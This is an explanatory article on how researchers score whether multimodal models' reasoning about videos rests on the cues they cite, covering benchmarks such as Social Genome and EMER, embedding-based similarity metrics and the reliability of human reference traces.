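# Do multimodal models' explanations of videos rest on the cues they cite? How cited evidence is scored, and what the scores show

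## What it means for a stated reason to be grounded in a video

A multimodal model takes in text together with images, video frames or sound and answers in text. People use such models to answer questions about videos, such as what happened, who spoke first, or how one person feels about what another has just said. The model can also write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step explanation of its answer, which usually cites details of the video as evidence. Researchers call a reason "grounded" when it has the right connection to the video. There are several kinds of connection, and a trace can have one kind without the others.

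### How a model receives a video

Software first samples still frames from the video, and the model works from those. Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, according to Google's developer documentation. At that rate, a glance that lasts four tenths of a second has about a 40% chance of falling on a sampled frame. Many models also limit the number of frames. *SOCIAL GENOME* (Mathur, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models reason about social interactions, tested seven models on one-minute clips. The open-source models had limits ranging from 16 frames, or roughly one every four seconds, to 2,000. Some recent Gemini models also offer an "agentic" mode, in which the model requests particular stretches of video or transcript depending on the question.

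Some video models also accept sound. They use separate encoders (networks that turn raw input into numerical units called tokens) for the frames and the audio. *OmniEncoder* (2026) gives typical rates of one or two frames per second for video and 25 per second for audio. According to *OmniScope* (2026), these models cut both streams into time windows of fixed length, place the visual and audio tokens of each window side by side, and process the whole sequence together with the question text.

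Other models receive only frames, or frames with a transcript, which does not record how the words sounded. Of the models that Mathur and colleagues tested, only Gemini 1.5 Flash processed audio, yet the others still cited vocal evidence. LongVA, for example, described a woman's "tone suggesting frustration" after a step about her dissatisfied face.

A cue is an observable detail in the video that a step cites as evidence. Visual cues are what a viewer can see, such as a gesture or a facial expression. Verbal cues are the words people speak, and vocal cues are the tone, pitch, pace and volume of their speech. Verbal and vocal cues often conflict, as when someone says a kind thing coldly. A step may also draw on external knowledge from outside the video, such as a social norm. For example, a man raising his arm is a visual cue, but identifying the movement as a "high five" and a sign of triumph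 takes external knowledge. Mathur and colleagues asked each model for five to ten steps, each with a modality tag to show which kind of evidence it cites.

A small invented case shows what such traces look like. In a short clip, Ana tells Ben that she got the job. The question is how Ben feels, and the correct answer is "disappointed". A person and a model each explain that answer:

| Human trace | Model trace |
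|---|---|
| h1 (visual): Ben looks down | e1 (visual): Ben looks at the floor |
| h2 (verbal): he says "that's great" | e2 (vocal): his tone is flat |
| h3 (vocal): his voice is flat | e3 (visual): he crosses his arms |
| h4 (external knowledge): polite congratulations often sound flat | e4 (external knowledge): such signs suggest disappointment |

In the clip, Ben does not cross his arms.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

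The model in this example answered correctly, so it would get full marks on a benchmark that scores only answers. But a model can often pick the right option without using the video. The best-known case is Social-IQ, a 2019 set of multiple-choice questions about videos of people interacting, which has a successor, Social-IQ 2.0.

Guo, Li and Haffari (2023), in *DeSIQ*, trained a small language model, T5-small, on the answer options alone, without the video or question. It chose correctly 100% of the time on Social-IQ and 63.35% of the time on Social-IQ 2.0, where random guessing among four options gives 25%. To find out why, they replaced each correct answer in the original dataset with the correct answer to a different question. The model still picked the replacement every time, even though it didn't answer the question. When they instead replaced the wrong options with correct answers to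 other questions, accuracy dropped to 25.03%. The model had evidently learned what correct answers in this dataset tend to look like. *Perceptual Score* (2021) had already reported a milder version of the problem. A classifier given only the answer text judged 68.65% of Social-IQ answers correctly, compared with 64.84% for a baseline that used every kind of input. The paper's analysis pointed to a bias in the sentiment of the answers.

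These were text models or simple classifiers. *VEGAS* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on Video-LLaVA, a video model, fine-tuned on Social-IQ questions with different parts of the input. It reached 69.57% accuracy from the options alone, 77.77% with the question added, and 77.34% with the video as well. When Video-LLaVA had to answer in its own words, its answers matched the correct option only 42.2% of the time with the question and video, and 49.5% with subtitles as well. The two settings are not strictly comparable, since the free answers came from a model without the Social-IQ fine-tuning and were graded by another language model. Still, the gap suggests that much of the multiple-choice score came from the options. The videos do contain usable evidence, since the accuracy of the VEGAS model, which selects frames relevant to the question, rose from 66.23% to 75.51%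 when it received the video.

Social-IQ is an extreme case, but newer benchmarks and models still have the problem. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), accuracy without video stayed above chance on all six benchmarks tested, and a black screen gave nearly the same result as no video. On EgoSchema, one of the six, accuracy with the black screen was 48.4%, where chance is 20%. Removing the question, however, brought accuracy down to about chance, so the clue came from how the question and options fit together, not from the options alone. In *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about caregiving videos, the four leading models scored between 82% and 85% with no frames, and adding frames changed their scores by −1.8 to +0.3 points.

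Other benchmarks are harder to answer without the video. *Video-Index* (2026) reports a score of 56.7% on Video-MME without the video, the same score with a single frame, and 70.2% with 32 frames. On *SIV-Bench* (2025), which also concerns social interaction, five models that received only the text scored close to the 20% expected from guessing.

A high score without video shows that the text was enough to reach the answer, but it does not prove that a model given the video ignored it. To learn more, researchers have to look at the model's stated reasons and decide what to ask about them.

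### Four questions about a cited cue

A cited cue passes the *presence* test if it is in the video. Ben looks at the floor and his voice is flat, so e1 and e2 pass, but e3 fails.

*Agreement* measures whether the reference trace, usually written by a person, cites the same cue. In the example, e1 corresponds to h1 and e2 to h3. Nothing in the human trace corresponds to e3, and the model leaves out h2, Ben's actual words.

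*Support* is the degree to which the cited cues, if true, would justify the answer. A lowered gaze and a flat voice make disappointment a reasonable reading of someone who has just heard a friend's good news, although tiredness would fit too. Ben didn't cross his arms, but if he had, that would strengthen the case a little.

*Dependence* means that the model's statement or answer would change if someone removed or altered the cue. A researcher can't determine this from the written trace and has to intervene, for instance by silencing the audio and running the model again. If the model still writes that Ben's tone is flat, that statement did not come from his voice.

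Each of the four can hold while the other three fail. Suppose the model had cited the following cues for Ben's disappointment:

| Cited cue | The facts of the case | What holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ben wears a green jumper | He does, but the human trace omits it, it says nothing about his mood, and recolouring it changes nothing in the output | Presence only |
| Ben holds a cup | It is a phone, and the human annotator made the same mistake; the object has no bearing on the answer, and editing it out changes nothing | Agreement only |
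| Ben crosses his arms | He does not, the human trace does not mention it, and the output stays the same whatever his arms do | Support only |
| Rain runs down the window behind Ben | The marks are dirt, no person would cite them, and rain is no reason to think him disappointed; yet cleaning the window in the footage changes the answer to "pleased" | Dependence only |

The window case is the least intuitive of these, because the model's answer depends on something in the picture that the model has misdescribed.

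Published examples show similar splits between whether a reason is true and whether it supports the answer. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that judged an image persuasive for the message "Make coffee at home" because it showed a coffee machine. The machine was there, but human raters found the image unpersuasive, and the mere sight of a coffee machine is weak evidence that an image will change anyone's habits. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the reverse case, in which a model wrongly stated that a bicycle was yellow, probably because of a yellow bus nearby, and gave the answer that followed from this, "yellow".

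In *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blanked out a video and asked an emotion-recognition model whether it showed a frown. The model answered yes, based on an angry voice. If the speaker had been frowning in the original footage, the same answer would have passed a test of presence, which checks only whether the cited cue appears in the footage.

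### What researchers mean by "faithfulness"

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for three of these properties, which makes their results hard to compare. The exception is agreement, which Han and colleagues, for example, measure as how many human-annotated cues a model recovers and call "utilization".

In one usage, which corresponds to presence, a trace is faithful if it is consistent with what the video or image shows. Li and colleagues call this "perceptual faithfulness" and check whether the objects mentioned in each step exist in the image.

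"Faithful" can also mean that a trace's reasoning is consistent with its final answer. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, and they note that such consistency is weaker than an accurate account of the model's internal decision process. *Video-R2* (2025) calls much the same property "think–answer consistency". This property is similar to support but weaker. For example, the trace "Ben crosses his arms, so he is delighted" is consistent with the answer "delighted", even though crossed arms don't justify that conclusion.

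In the third usage, which is the usual one in research on how models work, the stated evidence must have made a causal difference. Han and colleagues require that a statement about the video be causally attributable to the video. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) combine two senses in one definition, which requires the cited evidence to be causally relevant to the answer and to contain enough information to derive the correct one.

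Adding an adjective to "faithfulness" does not always make its meaning clear, because papers define "behavioral faithfulness" differently. Li and colleagues use it to mean that the trace reflects the process that led to the output. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) use it to mean that the steps stay consistent with the changing visual scene. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses it for whatever can be assessed from observed traces alone, and contrasts it with "mechanistic" faithfulness, which requires an intervention.

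These properties can change in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues measured all three on still images: whether the image supports the stated reasons, whether the decision is consistent with them, and whether the decision changes when the cited evidence does. Training on more varied explanations improved the first two but somewhat weakened the third.

### Basic measures

Scores for cited evidence rely on a few standard tools. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. *Cosine similarity* compares two such lists, **a** and **b**, by the angle between them:

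$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths as vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The same calculation works for real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries. "Ben looks down" and "Ben looks at the floor" should score high, which lets a program match e1 to h1 even though the wording differs.

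After matching the cues, researchers can calculate *cue recall*, the share of reference cues that the model cites, and *cue precision*, the share of the model's cited cues that match the reference. Excluding the external knowledge in h4 and e4, the human and model traces about Ben each have three cues, and two of them match, so recall and precision are both 2/3. Precision measures agreement with the reference, not whether the cited cues are really in the video. If the model had cited a real pause before Ben speaks instead of the imaginary crossed arms, its precision would still be 2/3, because the human trace doesn't mention the pause.

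*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. With $p_o$ for the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ for the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Rahman and colleagues compared human judgments of 120 reasoning steps with the labels from their automatic checker, which marks each step as supported, unsupported or unverifiable. The two agreed on 86% of steps, with a kappa of 0.79. These figures imply a chance agreement of about one third, as expected if the three labels were equally common. If nearly all the steps had carried the same label, making chance agreement 80%, the same 86% would have given a kappa of only 0.3. A high kappa shows that the raters apply the labels in the same way, but they can still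 share a mistake, as the annotator and the model did with Ben's phone.

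## How human reference traces are made

An agreement score can't be more reliable than the reference trace it is based on. When the annotator mistook Ben's phone for a cup, a model that made the same mistake earned credit for it. So it matters who writes the reference, what they know when they write it, and who corrects it.

### Building Social Genome

Mathur and colleagues built their benchmark, Social Genome, from the test set of Social-IQ 2.0. They chose it because nobody had published its answers online, so models were less likely to have been trained on them. The set contained 275 videos and 1,514 multiple-choice questions. The team dropped a question if at least two annotators thought more than one option could be correct. That left 1,486 questions and 272 one-minute videos of face-to-face interactions, all in English.

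The team then recruited annotators through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. All were adults in the United States who spoke fluent English and had finished high school. Each watched two videos and explained the answers to all the questions about them, around ten in total. Annotators spent about 25 minutes on each video.

Annotators worked in a spreadsheet that showed each question and its four options, with the correct one marked in yellow. They were asked to "describe the reasoning steps you took to reach the correct answer", using one row per step and giving five to ten steps where possible. They were to start with simple observations, such as a woman stepping back with her mouth wide open, and build up to interpretations, such as that she is surprised.

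Annotators also chose from four options for each step: visual, verbal, vocal and external knowledge. In the finished dataset, every step has one tag for modality (which can be "n/a") and another for whether it uses external knowledge, so a single step can both cite a cue and interpret it.

Finally, two of the authors watched every video and checked every trace for valid reasoning, correct tags and coverage of the relevant details. They sent unsatisfactory work back to the annotator and fixed small errors themselves, such as a "visual" tag on a vocal cue. This makes the traces fairly good evidence of presence and support, since someone other than the annotator compared each one with the video. But the checkers could not tell which cues the annotator had relied on.

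The result was 1,486 traces with 5,777 steps:

| Kind of evidence | Share of steps | Share of traces with at least one such step |
|---|---|---|
| Visual cue | 44% | 77% |
| Verbal cue | 27% | 63% |
| Vocal cue | 17% | 47% |
| External knowledge | 51% | not given (about two such steps per trace) |

The three kinds of cue add up to 88% of steps, so the other 12% cite no cue. If each step has at most one modality tag, at least 39% of all steps must combine a cue with external knowledge. Much of the dataset therefore consists of interpreted observations, which two people who saw the same gesture could word quite differently.

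The average trace has 3.89 steps and 43 words, which is shorter than the instructions requested. The length seems to depend partly on the question, though some annotators may have just wanted to finish. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people write a single step when they grasp the answer at once from implicit cues and background knowledge. The first step drew on external knowledge in 53% of one-step traces, compared with 20% of ten-step traces. Models also did worse on the questions with the shortest traces. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 70% of these correctly, compared with 80% of those with the longest traces. Annotators' impatience alone would not explain this gap. A viewer who grasps something at once may still have used several cues without writing them down, and a model that cites those cues gets no credit for them.

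### Sparse references and apparent errors

Lian, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Multimodal Emotion Recognition*, had the same difficulty building EMER, a set of 332 film and television clips with written evidence for the characters' emotions. They first annotated the cues by hand, but the descriptions were short and incomplete. So they had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, draft the visual cues from three frames per clip. GPT-4V could not interpret spectrograms (pictures of sound), so the draft "acoustic" cues came from the subtitles.

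Annotators then went through the drafts in two rounds. They deleted repetitions and cues that GPT-4V had invented, and added what was missing. A text model, GPT-3.5, combined the corrected cues with the subtitles into a final description. GPT-3.5 also counted the visual cues in these descriptions, and the average was 4.95 per clip.

*OV-MER* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, describes a later version of this procedure in which an audio model drafts the acoustic cues. The joint descriptions were longer than those written by people alone and covered more of the minor emotions. The team didn't recheck the text after GPT-3.5 merged it, because the model's output had consistently seemed reasonable to them.

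The references became fuller, but they were no longer independent of the models that researchers might test against them. *Emotion-Coherent Reasoning for Multimodal LLMs via Emotional Rationale Verifier* (2025) calls EMER "human-annotated", which leaves out GPT-4V's part in it. Lian and colleagues also tested GPT-4V on EMER, and it recovered 64.9% of the reference emotions in English, while the next best model recovered 52.5%. GPT-4V may have been the strongest model, but it may also have had an advantage because it had drafted the descriptions from which those emotions came.

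Even with this help, EMER's annotations turned out to be sparse. In *XEmoGPT*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name to explain emotions through specific cues, and compared its output with EMER's annotations. They scored recall and precision with partial credit, based on how close each cue was in meaning to the nearest cue in the other set. XEmoGPT had the highest recall of the models tested, but its precision was less impressive. Zhang and colleagues argue that it cited valid cues missing from EMER's annotations, and that the metric counted these as errors.

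To reduce the problem, they made EmoCue-Eval, a set of 400 samples with longer annotations that each contain more cues. They describe it as expert-annotated but say little about the annotation procedure. If omissions in EMER held precision down, a fuller reference should raise it. The table gives precision on EMER and then on EmoCue-Eval for XEmoGPT and two earlier emotion models. "Global" cues concern the emotional state as a whole.

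| Model | Visual cues | Audio cues | Global cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| XEmoGPT | 44.7 → 43.2 | 38.2 → 49.2 | 50.4 → 45.1 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | 51.1 → 49.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 | 49.5 → 41.7 |
| AffectGPT | 34.2 → 32.7 | 46.1 → 42.1 | 50.9 → 39.2 |

XEmoGPT's precision rose only for audio, by 11 points. The clips differ between the two sets, and the other models lost precision in every column, so EmoCue-Eval may be harder in general. If so, the audio gain is some support for the sparse-reference explanation, though shared vocabulary could also have produced it. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print from EmoCue-Eval, the reference describes the speaker's speech rate, pitch and volume, and XEmoGPT's output covers the same three properties in the same order. The printed EMER reference mentions a loud voice, a calm tone and a hint of laughter.

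Zhang and colleagues did not count how many of the unmatched cues are really in the clips, which would be a direct test. Their examples suggest the result would be mixed. For an EMER clip of a woman on the phone, XEmoGPT's output includes her light-coloured blazer and the soft lighting, which may well be there but are weak evidence of her feelings. For an EmoCue-Eval clip, the reference describes a smiling person who offers to teach someone to read, while the model's output describes slightly furrowed eyebrows and a closed mouth. This conflicts with the reference, so adding more cues to the reference would not make it match.

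### One trace per question

Social Genome has one human trace for each question, so it can't show how much a second person's trace would have differed. A second viewer who explained Ben's disappointment by his lowered gaze, his flat voice and the pause before he speaks would score 2/3 on both cue recall and cue precision, no better than the model that cited crossed arms that weren't in the video.

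Without a trace from a second person, nobody can tell whether 2/3 is a poor result or about the level of agreement to expect between two careful people. The same uncertainty affects Social Genome's similarity scores, because a second person would be unlikely to reach the maximum of 1.

Pooling several people's traces would help with precision, because a model could then get credit for citing the pause. It would also change what recall measures. The pooled list for Ben has four cues and the original model cites two of them, so its recall would fall from 2/3 to 1/2 even though its trace hasn't changed. A good explanation doesn't need to mention every available cue, but a long reference penalises a short explanation even if it is sufficient.

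Mathur and colleagues measured how far people agree on the answers by having two Prolific annotators per video answer the questions without seeing the solutions. The annotators were right 85.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. If the four options were equally common, that kappa would mean the two people chose the same option on about 70% of questions. Two people who both choose "disappointed" can still give different reasons, so these figures don't measure agreement between traces.

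The paper also reports kappas between 0.87 and 0.94 for agreement among trained raters who graded 48 model traces for qualities such as detail and validity. Those raters were judging the same text, though, and might have written quite different traces themselves.

Culture and language could add further variation. Half of Social Genome's steps rely on external knowledge, all of it from people living in the United States, and Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that social norms differ between cultures. EMER gives a small hint of the effect of language, because its descriptions exist in Chinese and in an English translation. GPT-3.5 extracted emotion labels from both versions, and the team compared the labels in English. The overlap was 0.82, where 1 would mean identical sets. Some of the difference may come from the translation itself.

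### Reasons written with the answer in view

Social Genome's annotators could see the correct answer while writing their traces. In pilot studies, Mathur and colleagues had compared traces written with and without the answer and found that knowing it did not change the traces' detail, structure or coherence. They therefore showed the answer to all annotators so that they could concentrate on explaining.

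People who didn't see the answers got 14.7% of the questions wrong, which suggests a problem with this. If the trace writers were about as accurate, on their own they would have chosen a different answer on roughly 220 of the 1,486 questions. Their traces for those questions can only describe how someone might defend the correct answer, not how the writers reached it.

The other traces may also be justifications made after the fact, and the pilots can't rule this out, because an invented reason can be as detailed and coherent as a genuine one. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) showed 80 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenters used a card trick to secretly swap the photographs, then asked participants to explain a choice they had not made.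 Participants noticed only 27.5% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they readily gave reasons, such as "I like big eyes".

The researchers compared 163 of these explanations with 228 explanations of real choices, using word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning, and found very few differences. In a similar earlier experiment, independent raters had found no difference in how specific, emotional or certain the explanations were. Detail and coherence, which Mathur and colleagues looked at in their pilots, are similar properties. The comparison with video traces is limited because the participants had four seconds to make a choice that had no correct answer, whereas a trace about a video has to cite things that a checker can look for. Checking the video can expose a false cue, but an invented reason can also cite a true one.

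*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) offers an account of where such reasons come from. It reviewed experiments in which people failed to report what had influenced them, and concluded that people have little or no direct access to their higher-order thought processes and instead cite whatever seems a plausible cause. In one experiment, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote an essay against their own opinion and their opinion shifted. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. Annotators who have just read the correct answer could similarly come to feel that they had seen it all along.

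Nisbett and Wilson argue that people can still report accurately what influenced them when the influence was noticeable and is a plausible cause. A flat voice meets both conditions, so people would probably cite it if it had shaped their judgment of Ben, but they might also cite it if it hadn't. They would be unlikely to cite something that influenced them but didn't seem relevant. Human traces may therefore over-represent conventional signs of an emotion. A language model can learn the same conventions from text, so its explanation could closely match a human trace even if the model didn't take the cue from the video.

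Psychologists have disputed this account ever since. Johansson and colleagues quote a critique by White, who argued that the original claim was untestable because nobody could establish how much introspection contributes to a report. Experiments that compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with outside observers' guesses had also been inconclusive. In *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, Hurlburt (1990) presents Nisbett and Wilson's debate with Ericsson and Simon as typical of the polarised views on introspection. Ericsson and Simon distinguished what people say while they work on a problem from what they say about it afterwards, and Social Genome's traces are of the second kind.

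More recent evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then described how they had decided. The researchers inferred the actual process from the pattern of choices and compared it with the descriptions. They interpret the results as evidence that people can introspect on how they choose, though the participants were explaining decisions they had made themselves.

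Mathur and colleagues accept that people and models may not fully capture in words why they reached an inference. Researchers could test how far people's stated reasons differ from their actual ones by having viewers answer before they see the solution, then varying the cues. For example, if Ben's tone matters to people as much as their traces suggest, fewer new viewers should answer "disappointed" when his voice is silenced.

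## Measuring similarity of meaning between model and human reasoning

Two people rarely describe the same observation in the same words, so searching for identical sentences would find almost no agreement between a model's trace and a human one. Researchers therefore compare the embeddings of the two texts, which is fast and gives the same result each time. When Han and colleagues scored traces during training, scoring with embeddings took 0.07 seconds per sample, while using a judge model (a language model that grades the trace) took 0.15 to 0.35 seconds. But two texts can have similar embeddings and still give conflicting accounts of what happened.

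### Social Genome's similarity scores

Mathur and colleagues split each model's output into steps at line breaks or numbers, or at full stops if it has neither. They drop steps that only repeat the question or the answer options. A text encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, then converts each remaining step into a vector, called an embedding. *TopiCLEAR* (2025) describes this encoder as a six-layer network that represents each text with 384 numbers. Its developers trained it on a large mixture of sentence pairs.

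Three scores use these vectors. *Similarity-Trace* combines the steps of each trace into a single vector and compares the two results, $\mathbf{R_M}$ for the model and $\mathbf{R_H}$ for the human:

$$S_{\text{trace}} = \cos(\mathbf{R_M}, \mathbf{R_H})$$

*Similarity-Step* works at a finer level. For each of the model's $n$ steps, it finds the most similar human step, and then averages these best matches:

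$$S_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{h}_j)$$

*Similarity-Num Steps* counts the model steps whose best match exceeds a threshold, which Mathur and colleagues set at 0.6 after some experimentation:

$$S_{\text{num}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left(\max_j \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{h}_j) > 0.6\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

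For the traces about Ben, suppose the encoder gives these best matches:

| Model step | Closest human step | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| e1: Ben looks at the floor | h1: Ben looks down | 0.82 |
| e2: his tone is flat | h3: his voice is flat | 0.88 |
| e3: he crosses his arms | h1: Ben looks down | 0.45 |
| e4: such signs suggest disappointment | h4: polite congratulations often sound flat | 0.62 |

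Similarity-Step is (0.82 + 0.88 + 0.45 + 0.62) / 4 = 0.69, and three steps are above the threshold. Similarity-Trace can't be calculated from these numbers because it depends on the vectors themselves.

The crossed arms (e3) are not in the video, but they score 0.45 because they are a form of body language. They still lower the average, which would be 0.77 without them. A real cue with no match, such as Ben's pause, could also lower it.

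The result also depends on how the reasoning is divided into steps. If the model had written "Ben looks at the floor and crosses his arms" as one step, and that step scored 0.70, Similarity-Step would rise from 0.69 to 0.73 even though the content was the same. Similarity-Step also ignores modality tags, so a visual step can get credit for resembling a step about external knowledge.

### Averaging over model steps or human steps

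Similarity-Step starts from the model's steps and asks whether each has a counterpart in the human trace. It is a soft version of cue precision. Starting from the human steps gives a soft version of cue recall. Zhang and colleagues calculate both in EmoCue-360, the measure behind the precision figures for XEmoGPT. A language model, deepseek-chat, first breaks each text into short cues and sorts them into visual, audio and global sets. For a set of model cues $C_M$ and the corresponding reference cues $C_H$, the formulas are:

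$$\text{Precision} = \frac{1}{|C_M|}\sum_{c \in C_M}\max_{h \in C_H}\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{h})$$

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|C_H|}\sum_{h \in C_H}\max_{c \in C_M}\cos(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{c})$$

They also report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the best matches for the four steps in Ben's human trace, h1 to h4, are 0.82, 0.35, 0.88 and 0.62. The low value is for h2, Ben's words "that's great", which the model never mentioned. If all four steps are treated as one set, recall is 2.67 / 4 = 0.67, precision is 0.69 as before, and F1 is 0.68. These values are close to the 2/3 from matching the cues by hand, but partly by coincidence, because soft scoring gives some credit to the invented crossed arms and the omitted words and takes some away from correct cues because of their wording.

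Keeping the visual and audio sets separate changes the scores. The model has two visual steps and the human trace has one, so the model's unmatched step lowers visual precision to (0.82 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.64, while visual recall is 0.82. The audio cues match at 0.88 in both directions.

MEP-Bench, the emotion benchmark of Han and colleagues, also starts from the human cues, but each one either counts as recalled or doesn't:

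$$\text{Cue recall} = \frac{1}{|C_H|}\sum_{h \in C_H}\mathbb{1}\left(\max_{c \in C_M}\cos(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{c}) > 0.6\right)$$

A language model extracts the cues here too, and the Qwen3-Embedding encoder produces the embeddings. Ben's trace scores 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The score depends heavily on the threshold. Because h4 passes with a similarity of only 0.62, a threshold of 0.65 would lower the score to 0.50.

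Averaging over model steps favours a short, cautious trace. If the model had written only "his tone is flat", Similarity-Step would be 0.88 instead of the full trace's 0.69. Writing that sentence four times would also give 0.88, and would raise Similarity-Num Steps to 4.

An average over human steps favours a long trace, because adding a cue can improve the best match for a human step but never worsen it. A model is therefore not penalised for listing every possible posture and tone. Zhang and colleagues' tests on the EMER clips show the trade-off between precision and recall. Emotion-LLaMA, which writes brief explanations, had higher visual precision than XEmoGPT, which writes long ones, but lower visual recall (39.1% compared with 51.7%).

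F1 discourages both strategies, but how well it does so depends on the reference. Reporting precision and recall separately is more useful because it shows whether a low score comes from extra cues or missing ones.

Researchers also use such scores to train models, which makes these incentives more important. Han and colleagues reward a model during training for each reference cue that it covers. A best match of 0.5 or less earns nothing, and higher values are rescaled so that a perfect match earns 1:

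$$s(h) = \frac{\max(M(h) - 0.5,\ 0)}{1 - 0.5}$$

Here $M(h)$ is the cue's best match among the clauses of the model's reasoning. For Ben's four human steps, the rewards would be 0.64, 0, 0.76 and 0.24, which average 0.41. The same four similarities give 0.67, 0.75 or 0.41, depending on how the formula treats partial matches.

Both this reward and MEP-Bench's recall compare cues using Qwen3-Embedding. Adding the reward to training raised cue recall from 58.0% to 62.6%. Some of that gain may reflect better use of the videos, but a model could also learn to write phrases that score as similar to typical reference cues. Recall doesn't penalize false cues, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from each.

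### Tests of EmoCue-360

EmoCue-360 uses a language model to extract the cues, so a different prompt could produce different scores. Zhang and colleagues wrote five prompts and used each to score XEmoGPT's output on EMER. Scores varied most for visual recall, where the highest and lowest differed by 0.9 percentage points. XEmoGPT led the next model on that measure by 2.6 points, so the choice of prompt probably did not determine which of the two ranked higher. The test covered only one extracting model, though, and another might divide the text differently.

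They also tested whether style affects EmoCue-360's scores. They wrote a template for an emotion description, inserted randomly chosen cues, and made 50 pairs of texts that shared the template but not necessarily the cues. BLEU and CIDEr, two older measures that compare words and short phrases, scored these pairs higher than XEmoGPT's real output on EmoCue-Eval, while EmoCue-360 scored them lower.

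This is good evidence that shared phrasing alone does not produce a high EmoCue-360 score. Zhang and colleagues call this property "insensitivity to text style", but showing that would also require keeping the cues the same and changing the style. If a plain list of Ben's cues and a flowing paragraph about them got different scores, the measure would still be sensitive to style.

### A weak model with the highest step score

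Mathur and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are more useful for judging the measures than for judging current models. Each model answered the questions with zero to 16 worked examples in its prompt. The table shows the results without examples and ratings from trained annotators who watched the videos. The annotators rated each trace from 1 to 5 on how often it referred to low-level behaviour ("fine-grained") and how much of the relevant content it covered ("comprehensive"). They also marked its reasoning as valid (1) or invalid (0).

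| Model | Accuracy | Similarity-Trace | Similarity-Step | Steps above 0.6 | Fine-grained | Comprehensive | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.4% | 0.516 | 0.434 | 1.04 | 4.25 | 4.75 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 0.463 | 0.402 | 0.62 | 3.50 | 5.00 | 1 |
| LLaVA-Video | 62.9% | 0.492 | 0.446 | 0.77 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1 |
| LongVA | 58.3% | 0.453 | 0.390 | 0.42 | 2.75 | 4.50 | 1 |
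| Video-ChatGPT | 35.6% | 0.448 | 0.452 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| VideoChat2 | 26.2% | 0.414 | 0.386 | 0.52 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0 |

Video-ChatGPT has the highest Similarity-Step, although it answered only about a third of the questions correctly and the annotators gave its traces the lowest possible marks. GPT-4o ranks fourth, although the annotators considered its traces fully comprehensive. When given one, two or four examples, Video-ChatGPT had a Similarity-Step of 0.47–0.48 and widened its lead, while its accuracy fell to 25–26%, about what guessing would give.

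The ratings come from a small sample. The annotators saw 48 traces from six models, each at four settings, or two traces per model and setting. Video-ChatGPT's ratings therefore rest on about eight traces, two of them from the 16-example setting, where its output had broken down into repeated letters and short words. Still, if half of its coherent traces had been valid, the chance of drawing six invalid ones in a row would be under 2%.

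The most likely explanation is length. Mathur and colleagues report that the number of steps in Video-ChatGPT's traces differed from the number in human traces by an average of 2.90, with either one or two examples. Human traces have 3.89 steps on average and never fewer than one, so a model that always wrote exactly one step would differ by 2.89. Video-ChatGPT was probably writing a single step most of the time, which is the best length for a score averaged over model steps.

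The number of matching steps fits this account. With one example, Video-ChatGPT produced 0.21 steps above the threshold per trace, or about one step in five if it wrote one step each time. Gemini produced 0.91, but it wrote about eight steps per trace, so only about one in nine matched. Gemini's traces had more in common with the human ones, but Similarity-Step also averaged in the steps with no close counterpart.

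Length doesn't fully explain Video-ChatGPT's lead. Without examples, its step-count difference was 3.43, which isn't evidence of one-step traces, although its lead over LLaVA-Video was then only 0.006. The content of its steps may also have helped. A general sentence about the people and events named in the question will resemble many human steps, because annotators were explaining the answer to the same question. The clean-up removed steps that simply repeated the question, but it could have missed loose paraphrases.

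LLaVA-Video with 16 examples shows a similar result. Its Similarity-Step of 0.486 is the highest in the study, yet the annotators gave those traces the minimum marks and judged none valid. Mathur and colleagues note that the model had begun to answer fewer questions. Its average counts at this setting are all exact multiples of 1/16, as they would be if only 16 traces were left to score, so this result is weak evidence.

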